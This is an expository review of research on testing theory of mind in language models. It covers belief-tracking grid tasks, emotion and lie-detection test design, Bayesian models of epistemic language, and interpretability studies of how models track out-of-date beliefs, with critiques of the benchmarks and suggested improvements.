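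Each situation comes with a question about a percept, one about a belief and one about an intention. The 6,000 questions are set in places such as a restaurant kitchen or a design studio. On the main score, a model gets credit only if it answers all three questions about a situation correctly.

Suppose four cooks are preparing a dish that needs bread, salad, tomato and meat. Ana knows about the bread and salad. Ben, who is next to her, tells her about the tomato. Cara knows about everything except the salad, and Dan knows about the bread and meat. Ana wants to learn what she is missing and share what others are missing. Whom will she approach next?

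Bortoletto and colleagues calculate the value of approaching someone by adding the number of pieces Ana can learn from that person to the number she can share.

| Ana's choice | If she heard Ben | If she did not hear Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Approach Cara | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Approach Dan | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Ana heard Ben, so she will approach Dan. A model that misses that she heard him will predict that she approaches Cara. A tester can see where the reasoning went wrong by asking whether Ana learned what Ben said (the percept question) and what she thinks she is still missing (the belief question).

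Bortoletto and colleagues tested 15 models and 20 people. The people saw the grid as an image, while many of the models were tested on both image and text versions. The table gives the percentage of situations in which all three answers were correct.

| What the agent in question does | People | Best model with images | Best model with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears a piece of information and chooses whom to approach | 85.0% | 11.5% | 42.5% |
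| Watches two others talk out of earshot and chooses whom to approach | 78.3% | 4.0% | 24.8% |
| Wants to help others and chooses what to tell them | 83.3% | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| Wants nobody to learn anything and chooses what to say | 81.7% | 25.5% | 61.3% |
| Wants to help one agent but not another and chooses what to say | 73.3% | 25.5% | 71.8% |

The second task was the hardest for models. The agent sees two others talking but is too far away to hear them. It knows what each was missing at the start and that they like to share, so it can conclude that each now has everything the other could offer. A procedure that changes an agent's record only when the agent witnesses something would not reach this conclusion, because the agent never hears the information. GPT-4o, given text, answered 19.8% of these belief questions correctly, while people, given images, answered 88.3% correctly.

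In the last task, the agent also has to consider whether the listener will share what it says. Suppose it wants to help Ben but not Cara, and Cara has just moved next to Ben. If it tells Ben something neither of them knows, Ben may pass it on, so it should tell him something Cara already knows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 71.8% on the text version, almost the same as people did.

Much of the difficulty with images came from reading the board. In the first task, GPT-4o answered 98% of the percept questions correctly with text but only 14.2% with images, far below the 50% expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions. Bortoletto and colleagues found that, in its answers, it often made up a coordinate system and then put the agents in the wrong places. The low scores with images are therefore weak evidence about how well these models reason about beliefs.

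In the five tasks as Bortoletto and colleagues describe them, the agents in the percept question are always close enough to hear each other, so a model that assumed everyone hears everything would get all of these questions right. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, answered 99% of the percept questions in the first task correctly but only 1.2% of the full sets. Adding matched situations in which the speaker is one cell too far away would show whether a model had checked the distance. GridToM makes a similar comparison with open and closed doors.

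### "Might", "must" and "more likely"

All of these tests treat a belief as a single answer, such as "Room 2". But people are often unsure, and they describe one another's beliefs with words such as "might" and "more likely". *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) studied how people judge such statements about a player in a maze. The player wants one of four gems, some of which are behind locked doors, and the keys may be in boxes.

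The researchers' model replaces the single record of an agent's belief with several possible states of the world, each with a weight. If the agent sees something that rules out one of these states, that state's weight drops to zero and the others grow to fill the gap. The probability that the agent gives to a statement is the total weight of the states in which it is true. Each word then has a threshold, which Ying and colleagues fitted to people's ratings:

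- might, could: 0.20
- may: 0.30
- likely: 0.70
- believes: 0.75
- should: 0.80
- must, certain: 0.95

For example, suppose there is one key, and the player assigns a probability of 0.5 to box 1, 0.3 to box 2 and 0.2 to box 3. The player then thinks the key might be in box 3, and thinks it is more likely to be in box 1 than in box 2. The player does not believe the key is in box 1, because 0.5 is below the 0.75 threshold. If the player opens box 1 and finds it empty, the probabilities for boxes 2 and 3 become 0.6 and 0.4. If box 2 is empty too, the player will think the key must be in box 3.

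In the model, a player knows something if the player believes it and it is true. This makes knowledge a kind of belief, which is the view Phillips and colleagues reject. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that people also consider whether a belief is justified, and that their model leaves this out.

An observer of the maze cannot see the player's probabilities, so the model uses inverse planning to infer them and the player's goal. It infers the player's initial belief from the route, then updates that belief using what the player sees.

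In one maze, after the player first walked away from box 3, both the people and the model gave fairly high ratings to the statement that the player believed box 3 was empty. Those ratings fell when the player opened box 2, found nothing, and turned back towards box 3. Ratings for the statement that the player had initially believed box 3 was empty fell less sharply, because the player might have been sure of this at first or might just have thought box 2 was a better choice. Once the player had passed up box 1 to return to box 3, both the people and the model gave a high rating to the statement that the player thought a key was more likely to be in box 3 than in box 1.

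The statements came from 42 people who watched some of the 20 mazes and wrote down what they thought the player believed. Another 198 people rated a selection of these statements. Ying and colleagues compared the average ratings with those of their model, two simplified versions of it, and two language models that could process images. The table gives the correlations.

| Source of the ratings | All statements | Current beliefs | Initial beliefs |
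|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Version in which the player does not plan to fetch keys | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| Version in which the player knows where the keys are | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4o, best result | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, best result | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

GPT-4o did best when it had images, a detailed written account of the player's movements, and people's ratings of the other four statements about the same maze. Even then, it often gave ratings of 0.8 or more to statements people thought unlikely. It was also worse at judging the player's initial beliefs, which can be inferred only from the route, than current beliefs, which depend largely on what the player has just seen.

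The comparison favours the Bayesian model somewhat, because Ying and colleagues chose its thresholds to match the same ratings. In another comparison, which did not depend on ratings, they checked whether each model scored each of the 469 statements higher for the maze the statement described than for similar mazes with different routes. The Bayesian model did so for about 70% of the statements. GPT-4o, given images and written accounts but no sample ratings, did so for 59% of the statements about current beliefs and 38% of those about initial beliefs. Some statements fit more than one maze, so even a perfect judge would not reach 100%.

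Both language models date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because, unlike a question with two options, it can show whether a model's confidence in a statement rises and falls with the evidence.

### Tracking beliefs in groups in 2026

More recent results come from FANToM, which uses conversations instead of a board but also tests whether a model can track who was present when. Suppose Gianna leaves a chat, the others talk about training a dog, and then Gianna returns. The model has to say what Gianna believes about the dog, and list everyone who could answer a question about it and everyone who has heard a particular piece of information. The strictest score gives credit for a set of questions only if the model answers all of them correctly.

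In 2023, the best model on this score was GPT-4, with 12.3%. In 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 67.4% on a sample of 174 sets, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. People scored 87.5% in the original 2023 study. With a sample this size, chance could shift GPT-5.5's score by about seven percentage points either way, much less than the gap between GPT-5.5 and people. The comparison is not exact, though, because a language model graded the 2026 answers, while simpler programs graded those from 2023.

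The models did much better when they could choose between two stated beliefs than when they had to list everyone who knew a particular fact. People scored about the same on every type of question, as one would expect if they answered all of them from a single understanding of the conversation.

Some of the models' mistakes came from not accounting for who was absent. Before Nathaniel joined one conversation, Josue described volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Claude Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story. Other mistakes came from too much caution. GPT-5.5 left a participant off a list because he had not explicitly confirmed taking in a remark, even though he was there when the others discussed it.

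A few items have doubtful answers. In one conversation, Elena hears about Collin's family tradition for New Year's Eve and leaves. Nina then joins and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. According to the answer key, Collin believes that Nina does not know about the tradition, because she was not there. The tested model answered that he believes she does, since he seems to have mistaken her for Elena. That answer is at least as reasonable as the official one, which is based only on who was present.

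## Testing emotion and deception on a board

Like the belief tasks, the lake task in 2D-ATOMS depends on what an agent has seen. One agent pushes another into the water, and a third agent, the observer, either sees this or doesn't. In some items a helper then pulls the victim out. The tested model must say how the observer most likely feels about one of the others. The options are "no strong emotion" and either "angry", for questions about the pusher, or "respectful", for questions about the helper.

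### What the lake task requires

Ma and colleagues count an emotional answer as correct only if the observer witnessed the event. Each question offers only one emotion, so the model never has to choose between anger and respect. It can work out whether the observer could see the lake and, if so, pick the emotional option. The same reasoning would give the right answers if the options were "knows about the push" and "does not know about the push".

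The rest of the task relies on a stock rule that people who witness cruelty get angry. Like about half of the emotion measures in ATOMS, it pairs a typical situation with a typical feeling, which the ATOMS team's definition of theory of mind excludes. The rule is the same for every observer, so only what an observer could see matters. Judging what it could see does involve another mind, because a model that applied the rule without checking the observer's view would call an observer angry even if it hadn't seen the cruelty.

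The task is easy to defend as a first demonstration. None of the three grid-world benchmarks in Ma and colleagues' review tested emotions or non-literal communication, and they wanted to show that a simple board can represent both moved balls and social events. They accurately describe the task as a test of the link between perception and emotion, but its score does not measure emotion understanding in general.

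Two small changes would make the task harder to pass without thinking about feelings. One is to offer "angry", "respectful" and "sympathetic" together, so the model must match each feeling to the pusher, the helper or the victim. The other is to make some pushes accidental. A wall could hide the lake from the pusher but not from the observer, who could see that the pusher could not have known about the water. The observer's anger would then depend on what it thought the pusher meant to do.

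### Checking a claim against a path

The non-literal communication task is about lying. An agent has to visit every object on the board but visits only some of them. In the prompt, the agent then claims to have visited a particular object, such as the blue ball, and the question is whether it is telling the truth. A program picks the object at random, so the claim is sometimes true and sometimes false.

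To answer, the model goes through the list of positions and checks whether the agent reached the blue ball. This is harder than the reality check, which a model can pass using only the agent's last position, but neither requires the model to consider what the agent believes, wants, or hopes the listener will think.

A false statement is a lie only if the speaker thinks it is false and wants the listener to believe it. The ATOMS classification makes this distinction, with separate entries for lies told to avoid trouble or get one's way, white lies that spare someone's feelings, and untrue statements by people who don't know they are wrong. For the last of these, children hear a story about a character who has forgotten something. Ma and colleagues describe the 2D-ATOMS task as judging whether the agent is being deceptive, but its answer would be the same whether the speaker was lying or had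 forgotten.

### Separating a lie from an honest mistake

The smallest useful change is to vary what the speaker believes while keeping its path and words the same. An agent normally knows where it has been, so the designer needs a way for it to be wrong about what it visited, such as closed boxes.

Suppose the speaker sees a blue ball go into box A and a red ball into box B, and then waits in a side room. Another agent may swap the balls in the meantime. The speaker then walks to box A, leaves it closed, and reports that it has been to the blue ball.

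| While the speaker waits | Speaker thinks box A holds | Box A holds | Is the claim true? | Does the speaker believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the balls | Blue | Blue | Yes | Yes |
| The balls change places behind a shut door | Blue | Red | No | Yes |
| The balls change places in full view | Red | Red | No | No |
| They change places in full view, then change back behind a shut door | Red | Blue | Yes | No |

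A model can fill in the fourth column by comparing the claim with the board, but it must track the speaker's belief to fill in the fifth. The fifth column separates the honest mistake in the second row from the apparent lie in the third. In the last row, the speaker tries to mislead but accidentally tells the truth. Giving credit only when all four rows are correct would prevent a model from passing by checking the facts alone.

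The designer should also vary what the speaker gains. In 2D-ATOMS the speaker has no reason to lie, because a program chose its claim. It could instead earn a reward for every visit it reports. This matters most when the observer cannot tell what the speaker believes. Suppose the claim is false, and the speaker is equally likely to have seen the swap or missed it. A speaker who missed it always makes the claim. A speaker who saw it makes the claim 5% of the time if there is nothing to gain and 80% of the time if there is a reward. The probability that the false claim is a lie is then

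0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1) = 5% without a reward

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 1) = 44% with one

An observer can detect a lie by applying inverse planning to speech, inferring which combination of belief and motive would make the speaker say what it said. A model that detects lies this way may still be unable to plan one, so planning needs a separate test in which the model acts. Jokes, irony and other non-literal speech would need their own tasks.

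### Emotion as a calculation

The lake task links an event directly to a feeling. Appraisal theory, a long-standing approach in psychology, instead holds that a person's emotion depends on how they evaluate the event, for example whether they wanted or expected it, who caused it and whether they could have changed it. The same event can therefore produce different feelings in different people.

Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a working model in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. They used "Split or Steal", a game from a British television show in which two players secretly choose whether to split or steal a pot of money. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player gets everything. If both steal, neither gets anything.

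The model first uses inverse planning to infer from a player's choice what the player cares about and expects. Leaving out some adjustments, it values an outcome as

value = a × money won − b × amount ahead of the other player − c × amount behind

The weights a, b and c differ between players. Someone with a high b dislikes taking more than a fair share, and someone with a high c dislikes getting less than the other player. Players also care to varying degrees about what the audience will conclude about their weights. A player who splits probably has a higher b than one who steals, and probably expects the other player to split too.

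When the other player's choice comes out, the model compares the outcome with these wants and expectations in four ways:

- how good the outcome is by the player's own values
- how much better or worse it is than the player expected
- how much better or worse it would have been if the other player had chosen differently
- how much better or worse it would have been if the player had chosen differently

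These comparisons, applied to money, fairness and reputation, give 19 numbers. The last step turns those numbers into ratings for 20 emotions, including joy, relief, envy and guilt. Houlihan and colleagues fitted this step to the predictions of 554 people instead of writing definitions of the emotions. Each person saw the outcomes of eight games and rated how strongly one player would feel each emotion.

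They then tested the model on ratings from 1,512 people, who also saw a photograph and a short description of each player, such as "Software engineer at Google". They compared the model with two reduced versions. One assumed players had typical wants and expectations whatever they had chosen, and the other assumed players cared only about money. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with people's ratings. The last column measures how well each version predicted the difference between ratings of a particular player and ratings of players shown without such a description.

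| Version of the model | Emotion ratings | Differences for particular players |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Learns nothing from the player's choice | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Players care only about money | 0.66 | 0.12 |

A model can reach 0.76 without working out what this player wanted. Winners are mostly happy and losers mostly aren't, so a model of a typical player does well on average, but it fails almost completely to predict how one person's reaction will differ from another's. For instance, people thought a software engineer who split and lost everything would feel more envy than a city councilman who did the same, because they thought the engineer cared more about not ending up worse off than the other player. The full model made the same prediction. Its 0.44 is still modest, partly because people disagreed about how the descriptions should change their ratings. It also used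 other people's ratings of what each player wanted and expected to make these predictions.

Some of the results would be hard to explain with stock reactions. People predicted that a player who took the whole pot would feel more guilt than one who took half, but about the same joy, despite winning twice as much. They expected a player left with nothing to feel more envy after splitting and more regret after stealing. The version based only on money did not capture most of the social emotions.

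All of these ratings are other people's predictions. Houlihan and colleagues did not ask the contestants how they felt. They say they were modelling people's everyday theory of emotion, whether or not it is correct. They also left out emotions about an uncertain future, such as hope and fear.

### A board version

A grid world can provide the inputs for this calculation, because the designer controls what an agent wants, what it has seen and what it gets. Suppose an agent sees a blue ball go into a box. Another agent later replaces it with a white ball, either in full view of the first agent or behind a shut door. The first agent then opens the box and finds the white ball. Earlier boards have shown which colour it prefers, for example by letting it walk past a nearer white ball to reach a blue one. The results below assume that a ball of the preferred colour is worth 10 to the agent and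 any other ball is worth 4.

| Colour the agent likes | Did it see the change? | Value expected | Value obtained | Difference | Likely feeling on opening the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | No | 10 | 4 | −6 | Disappointment |
| Blue | Yes | 4 | 4 | 0 | Little change |
| White | No | 4 | 10 | +6 | Pleasant surprise |
| White | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 | Contentment |

This is close to the story of Ella the elephant and her can of drink, except that here the agent finds out what is inside. The last event is the same in every row, so to answer, a model has to infer the agent's preference from one set of movements and the agent's expectation from a door, then combine the two.

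The designer could add responsibility by changing who caused the outcome. If the agent chose between two closed boxes and its preferred ball was in the other one, regret would be a natural answer. If another agent took the preferred ball knowing who wanted it, anger would be more likely. Split or Steal could also be played on the board almost unchanged, with two agents each choosing a door without seeing the other's choice.

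The same boards can produce questions that require reasoning backwards from an emotion to its cause. *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues, 2024) does this with stories. In one, Amy applies to a state college and a private college and gets into only one. Each story has eight versions, which combine two possible desires, two levels of perceived control, and two outcomes. The researchers then hide one element and ask a model to infer it. For example, a model might read that Amy got into the state college and is joyful, and have to say which college she wanted. On a board, the question could be which colour a disappointed agent had hoped to find, which a model can't answer just by associating opening boxes with being pleased.

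### Deciding which emotion is right

In the board version, the simulator fixes the first five columns of the table, but the feelings in the last column are a matter of judgement. Gandhi and colleagues found that such judgements can be badly wrong. They used psychological theory to assign an emotion to every story in advance, then asked 567 people to choose one. In the stories about safety and expectation, the assigned emotion matched the participants' choices only 41% of the time, while an individual participant agreed with the majority of the others 69% of the time. Random guessing would match 25% of the time. One assigned label was "relieved" for a person who had expected to be safe and was, which sounds odd and may partly explain the low agreement.

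They therefore scored the models against the majority of participants. On the stories about goals and control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same emotion as the majority 62% of the time, compared with 64% for an individual participant. A grid-world test needs ratings from people for the same reason, and it should let them choose more than one emotion. A person can feel several emotions at once, which complicates the inference (*Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, 2025).

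Studies of real people can use another standard, the person's own report of what they felt. For *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 accounts of emotional events from the people who had lived through them. The narrators explained how they had seen the situation, rated it on 22 scales, such as how much control they had, and chose the emotions they had felt. Five outside readers then did the same for half of the accounts. Board tests can't use this standard because a simulated agent has no feelings to report.

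Sun and colleagues' method of scoring each step separately would work there, though, and their results show why it matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 identified the narrators' negative emotions better than the outside readers. When scored account by account, all six models tested did worse than the readers on positive emotions, often missing hope and gratitude. At the intermediate step, the models had the most trouble judging how much control the narrator had, how certain things were and who was responsible, the last of which is needed to tell an accidental push into a lake from a deliberate one.

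The researchers also tested whether the models' answers depended on this intermediate step. In cases where a narrator and a reader had judged the situation in opposite ways, they replaced the narrator's explanation with the reader's and checked whether the model's predictions moved in the same direction as the human ratings. Predictions from Claude, GPT-5.2 and the small open model Qwen 3.5 generally did. Llama 3.1, another small model, responded more weakly, although it too had beaten the readers at naming negative emotions. It seems to have relied more on associations between situations and feelings, which are all that the lake task requires.

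### Emotional processing in a false-belief task

So far, the model has had to infer emotion. Chulo and Joshi (2025), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, asked whether a model also uses its processing of emotion when it answers questions about belief. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) included their paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a January workshop in Singapore.

Chulo and Joshi used Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and 1,000 false-belief stories. In a typical story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a colleague swaps it for almond milk without her noticing, and the model must say which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. They took the difference between the model's internal activity on correct and incorrect answers and added it to the activity while the model worked, a technique called steering. Accuracy rose from 32.5% to 46.7%.

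To find out what had changed inside the model, Chulo and Joshi trained 45 probes, each meant to detect one kind of mental activity, such as perceiving emotion or questioning an assumption. They trained the probes on short first-person passages that Gemma itself had written, then counted the middle layers in which each probe detected its activity. After steering, the count rose by an average of 1.73 layers for perceiving emotion and 1.63 for generating hypotheses, and fell by 1.24 for questioning. They concluded that the model succeeds at these tasks through emotional understanding rather than analytical reasoning.

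The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the steered model still did slightly worse than chance, and it is hard to tell what successful reasoning about belief looks like inside a model that isn't succeeding. Steering changed 217 answers from wrong to right, so about 75 must have changed from right to wrong.

The names of the probes may also mislead. Noor's story contains no emotion for anyone to notice, but a probe trained on passages about noticing feelings might respond to any text about somebody's inner life. If so, the result would mean only that steering made the model attend more to Noor's point of view. Steering also changed the probe readings and the answers together, but Chulo and Joshi did not test whether one change caused the other. They could suppress the activity that the emotion probes detect and see whether the gain in accuracy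 disappears. Grid-world belief items would suit that experiment well, because a trajectory of turns and steps contains no emotional language for the probes to detect.

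## Whether a right answer requires reasoning about minds

A model may answer a theory-of-mind question wrongly because it failed to track events, not because it reasoned badly about anyone's mind. Yi, Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how much of the difficulty comes from tracking events in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026).

### Keeping track of events

Yi and colleagues built a system, PDDL-MIND, that leaves the record-keeping to an ordinary program. PDDL is a formal language for describing planning problems. The system works in four steps:

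1. The language model translates the opening scene into a list of facts, such as that Mary is in the bathroom.
2. It translates the story into a list of actions from a fixed set: move, open, close, grab, drop, ask and tell.
3. The program carries out these actions in order, skipping any that are impossible, and after each one writes down what the characters have seen and heard.
4. The language model answers the question from this record.

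They tested it mainly with GPT-4o. One question set, MMToM-QA, has 600 questions about what a person moving around an apartment wants or believes. Another, MuMa-ToM, has 900 examples in which several people act and talk.

| What GPT-4o worked from | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| A list of standard actions, without the program's record | 77.4% | 79.6% |
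| The program's record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People, for comparison | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that errors on these question sets come mainly from unreliable reading and record-keeping rather than weak reasoning about beliefs. Reading seems to have been the bigger obstacle, since rewriting the prose as a list of standard actions accounts for 16 of the 27 points gained on MMToM-QA and 38 of the 47 gained on MuMa-ToM.

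The gains look different when the MMToM-QA scores are split by type of question.

| Model | Belief, from the text | Belief, from the record | Goals, from the text | Goals, from the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 91.0% | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 51.5% | 89.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 70.6% | 80.3% | 42.0% | 68.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little room to improve on beliefs. On goals, its score rose from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing between two options, to 89%.

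The record probably helps with goals because it lists what the person has seen. The original text lists the contents of every cupboard before describing the person's movements, so the reader has to work out what she saw when she opened the microwave. PDDL-MIND's program works this out for the model. But working out what someone can see, and therefore knows, is part of theory of mind, so some of the improvement that Yi and colleagues credit to state tracking may come from doing part of the mental-state reasoning for the model. They also acknowledge that the gains may partly reflect how well the questions fit their fixed list of actions.

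They inspected 40 questions that GPT-4o still got wrong with the full system. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete. For example, the model once classified a kitchen cabinet as a place rather than a container, so the program rejected the action of opening it and the record stopped there. In the other 27 cases the record was right, but GPT-4o reasoned incorrectly from it. Since the full system was wrong on about 12% of all questions, these reasoning errors affect roughly 8% of all questions. With so few cases inspected, reasoning errors could plausibly make up anywhere from about half to four-fifths of the system's mistakes.

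One of these reasoning errors concerns Karen, who opens and closes the fridge, then opens and closes a microwave that contains a bag of chips. The question is whether she has been trying to get chips or a remote control. GPT-4o wrote that leaving the chips suggested she wanted something else, but still answered chips. Inverse planning would give the remote control as the answer, because someone who wanted chips would probably have taken them.

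A grid-world designer can run this kind of check easily, because the simulator already records everything that happens. The designer could first give the tested model only the list of actions, then add the position of every object after each action, and finally add a list of what each agent could see. If the score rose at the second stage, the model had trouble tracking the board. If it rose only at the third, the model had trouble working out what the agents saw. PDDL-MIND provides both kinds of added information together.

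Yi and colleagues also argue that a test with a fixed list of actions and fixed effects contains an algorithm for working out what happened, and that a model can succeed by recovering it. This argument applies even more strongly to grid worlds than to stories, and MiniGrid fits the description closely. One remedy they suggest is to let the same verb have different effects in different items. On a board, for instance, some doors could be glass, so that shutting them would not block an agent's view. A model that had only learned to associate shut doors with outdated beliefs would get these items wrong.

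### Right answers alongside wrong accounts of belief

In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) asked models to list what every character in a story believes, including what the characters believe about one another. They used 895 short stories from an existing benchmark and compared each model's list with a reference list.

In one story, Xiao Gang and Zhang Wei find a shirt in a box. Zhang Wei leaves, and Xiao Gang moves the shirt to a drawer. Llama 3.3 70B answered all six questions about this story correctly, including one about where Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei will look for the shirt (the box). Yet in its list of beliefs, the model wrote that Xiao Gang thinks Zhang Wei knows about the move, in which case Xiao Gang would expect him to look in the drawer.

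Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar mistake with a joke. Bohan sees a friend's enormous dog and says his friend has an elephant, not a dog. The model correctly answered that he was joking, but its list of Bohan's beliefs included both that his friend has a dog and that she has an elephant and no dog.

The models did not necessarily guess in such cases. Bawatneh and colleagues asked for the list separately from the answers, so the list may not describe whatever produced them, and a mistake in a long list may be a slip. Even so, a correct answer to "Where will he look?" is weak evidence that the model can say who knows what. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best at both writing lists and answering the ordinary questions, but Gemma 3 27B came second of nine models on the lists and last on the questions.

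The lists were better on events than on characters' mental states. Bawatneh and colleagues scored them out of 100, penalising both missing and unsupported entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 for plain facts about the story and 53 for what characters believe about the world. In a second task, models received the reference beliefs and had to label each one as private, shared by some characters, or known to all. No model got more than 75% of these labels right.

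The exact scores depend on how Bawatneh and colleagues graded the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and GPT-5 decided which entries matched. When they replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3, the scores of the five models they compared rose by 14 to 19 points, although the ranking hardly changed. A designer could avoid this problem in a board task. After each event in the Red and Green ball task, the model could fill in where the ball is, where each agent thinks the ball is, and where each agent thinks the other thinks it is. A program could then check every entry and give credit only if all of them are correct.

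### One mechanism for beliefs, photographs and code

Following events correctly is not enough to show that a model thinks about minds, since it may have a method that works equally well for things without minds. Sahin and colleagues tested this by looking inside Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, while it solved three kinds of task:

- Alice sees a taco truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. The owner then moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
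- A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, and the owner then moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- A line of Python code makes b a copy of the list a, and a later line changes a. What does b contain?

In each case, something represents the world as it was before a change. Each task also has a version in which the representation is up to date: Alice watches the truck move, the photographer takes the picture after the change, or b is another name for a and changes with it.

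The researchers took the output of one attention head from a run in which Alice had not seen the truck move and inserted it into a run in which she had. If that head encodes that her belief is out of date, the model's answer should shift towards the truck's old address. To make sure that the head was not simply encoding the answer, they swapped the addresses in one of the two stories so that both had the same correct answer. They repeated this for all 1,920 heads and all three tasks.

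Attention heads in the middle layers responded to whether the representation was out of date, and a largely separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Much the same middle-layer heads mattered in each task. Their effects in the belief task correlated at 0.90 with their effects in the code task and at 0.76 with those in the photograph task.

Sahin and colleagues then measured how the activity of 22 of these heads differed between out-of-date and up-to-date cases, and added that difference while the model was answering. On questions about beliefs, the difference measured on photographs had 111% of the effect of the one measured on beliefs, and the difference measured on code had 75%. Transfer from beliefs to code was weaker. On questions about code, the difference measured on beliefs had 36% of the effect of the one measured on code.

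These results make it unlikely that the model was only reproducing memorised versions of the Sally-Anne story, since the Python task contains no story. But they cover only part of the process, because Sahin and colleagues intervened at the last word of the prompt, when the model may already have computed whether Alice saw the truck move. That step requires different information in each task, such as Alice's line of sight or the order in which the photographer and the owner acted. The model could do this with a mechanism specific to reasoning about minds and then pass the result to the general heads.

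The stories also involve only one belief and two possible places. In the Red and Green ball task, by contrast, Red's belief can be up to date while Green's belief about Red's belief is not, so a single signal meaning "out of date" would not be enough. The model would also need to track whose belief it was. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nikhil Prakash and others, which found that models link each character to an object and its state. It also found that another signal, which depended on whether one character could see another act, controlled whether the model included a change in a character's belief.

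### Machinery shared with language use

Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for overlap between theory of mind and pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks and pragmatic tasks had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation alone could just reflect stronger models doing better on tasks of every kind.

The researchers therefore searched 20 of the models for units that were more active on stories about mental states than on control items. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch turns her offer into 1 euro, and Ben angrily rejects it. The theory-of-mind question is what Ben believes (that Nora is trying to cheat him), and the control question is how much money he now has. The researchers switched off the units that responded most to the theory-of-mind questions, never more than 1%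 of the total, and compared the damage with that from switching off an equal number of units that responded least.

Averaged over all models and methods, this lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than the comparison did. The difference came mainly from two of the four sets of stories used to find the units. For units found with stories about what speakers intend, the damage was not clearly greater than for the comparison units, even though the units from those stories should have had the most to do with pragmatics. The researchers also could not show that pragmatics was impaired more than general language ability, and they call their evidence "suggestive".

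In a further test on selected models, switching off the same units also damaged entity tracking, the ability to remember what is where after a series of changes. This suggests that what the two abilities share includes a general means of following changing situations, which agrees with Sahin and colleagues' results.

### What general machinery rules out

Brain studies give some reason to expect a dedicated system for thinking about minds. In people, a region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and researchers usually take this to mean that the brain has such a system. Sahin and colleagues did not find an equivalent in Qwen2.5-14B, but did not rule one out.

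The lack of a dedicated system would not by itself mean that the model lacks theory of mind, because the ability could draw on parts that also do other jobs. People use memory and language when they think about others, and are still considered to have theory of mind.

The more serious worry is that a model might treat a person like a photograph, as a fixed record of what they saw. This would give the right answer in the taco-truck story because Alice learns nothing after she drives away. But people draw conclusions and change their minds, so a useful test would include a case in which treating a person as a fixed record gives the wrong answer.

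Suppose that in the Red and Green ball task, Red sees the ball in Room 2, takes a picture of it, and waits in Room 1 with the door shut while Green moves the ball to Room 3 and shuts that door. Red then comes out, sees no ball in the main room, and finds Room 2 empty. The picture still shows the ball in Room 2, but Red knows the ball was not in Room 1 and should conclude that it is in Room 3, without having seen it there. A model that had only learned to return the old location for anything out of date would answer "Room 2" both when asked where the ball is in the picture and when asked where Red thinks it is. If a model told the picture and the belief apart here and on boards with different layouts, it would matter much less that some of the same attention heads were involved in both.

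### Answers that should agree with one another

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* that, to count as a theory, theory of mind should be coherent, abstract and consistent. A coherent theory combines beliefs, desires and costs systematically. An abstract one applies in the same way to situations that differ only on the surface. A consistent one uses the same model to predict and explain behaviour. For example, a person who predicts that a hungry man will go to the kitchen should also, on seeing him go there, consider that he may be hungry.

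They tested GPT-4o in two imaginary settings. In ContainerWorld, Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside but has a belief about what each one holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. The model must say which container he will open. MovieWorld has the same structure, with waiting in place of walking. A visitor to a foreign film festival can see a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90, and has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both.

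Muchovej and colleagues asked about every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, 243 in each of two settings. They compared the answers with a full set of rules, which combines all the relevant factors as a person would, and with simpler rules that leave some of them out. In both settings, GPT-4o's answers matched the full rules best, which is evidence of coherence.

ContainerWorld is an easy test of this, though. Jason has a reason to cross the room only if he dislikes one fruit, thinks the box holds nothing else, and thinks the basket holds something he likes. If every combination is equally common, the share of such cases is

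2/3 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/27, or about 15%

"Box" is therefore the right prediction 85% of the time. GPT-4o agreed better with the full rules than with a rule that always chooses the nearer container, so it did not answer "box" every time.

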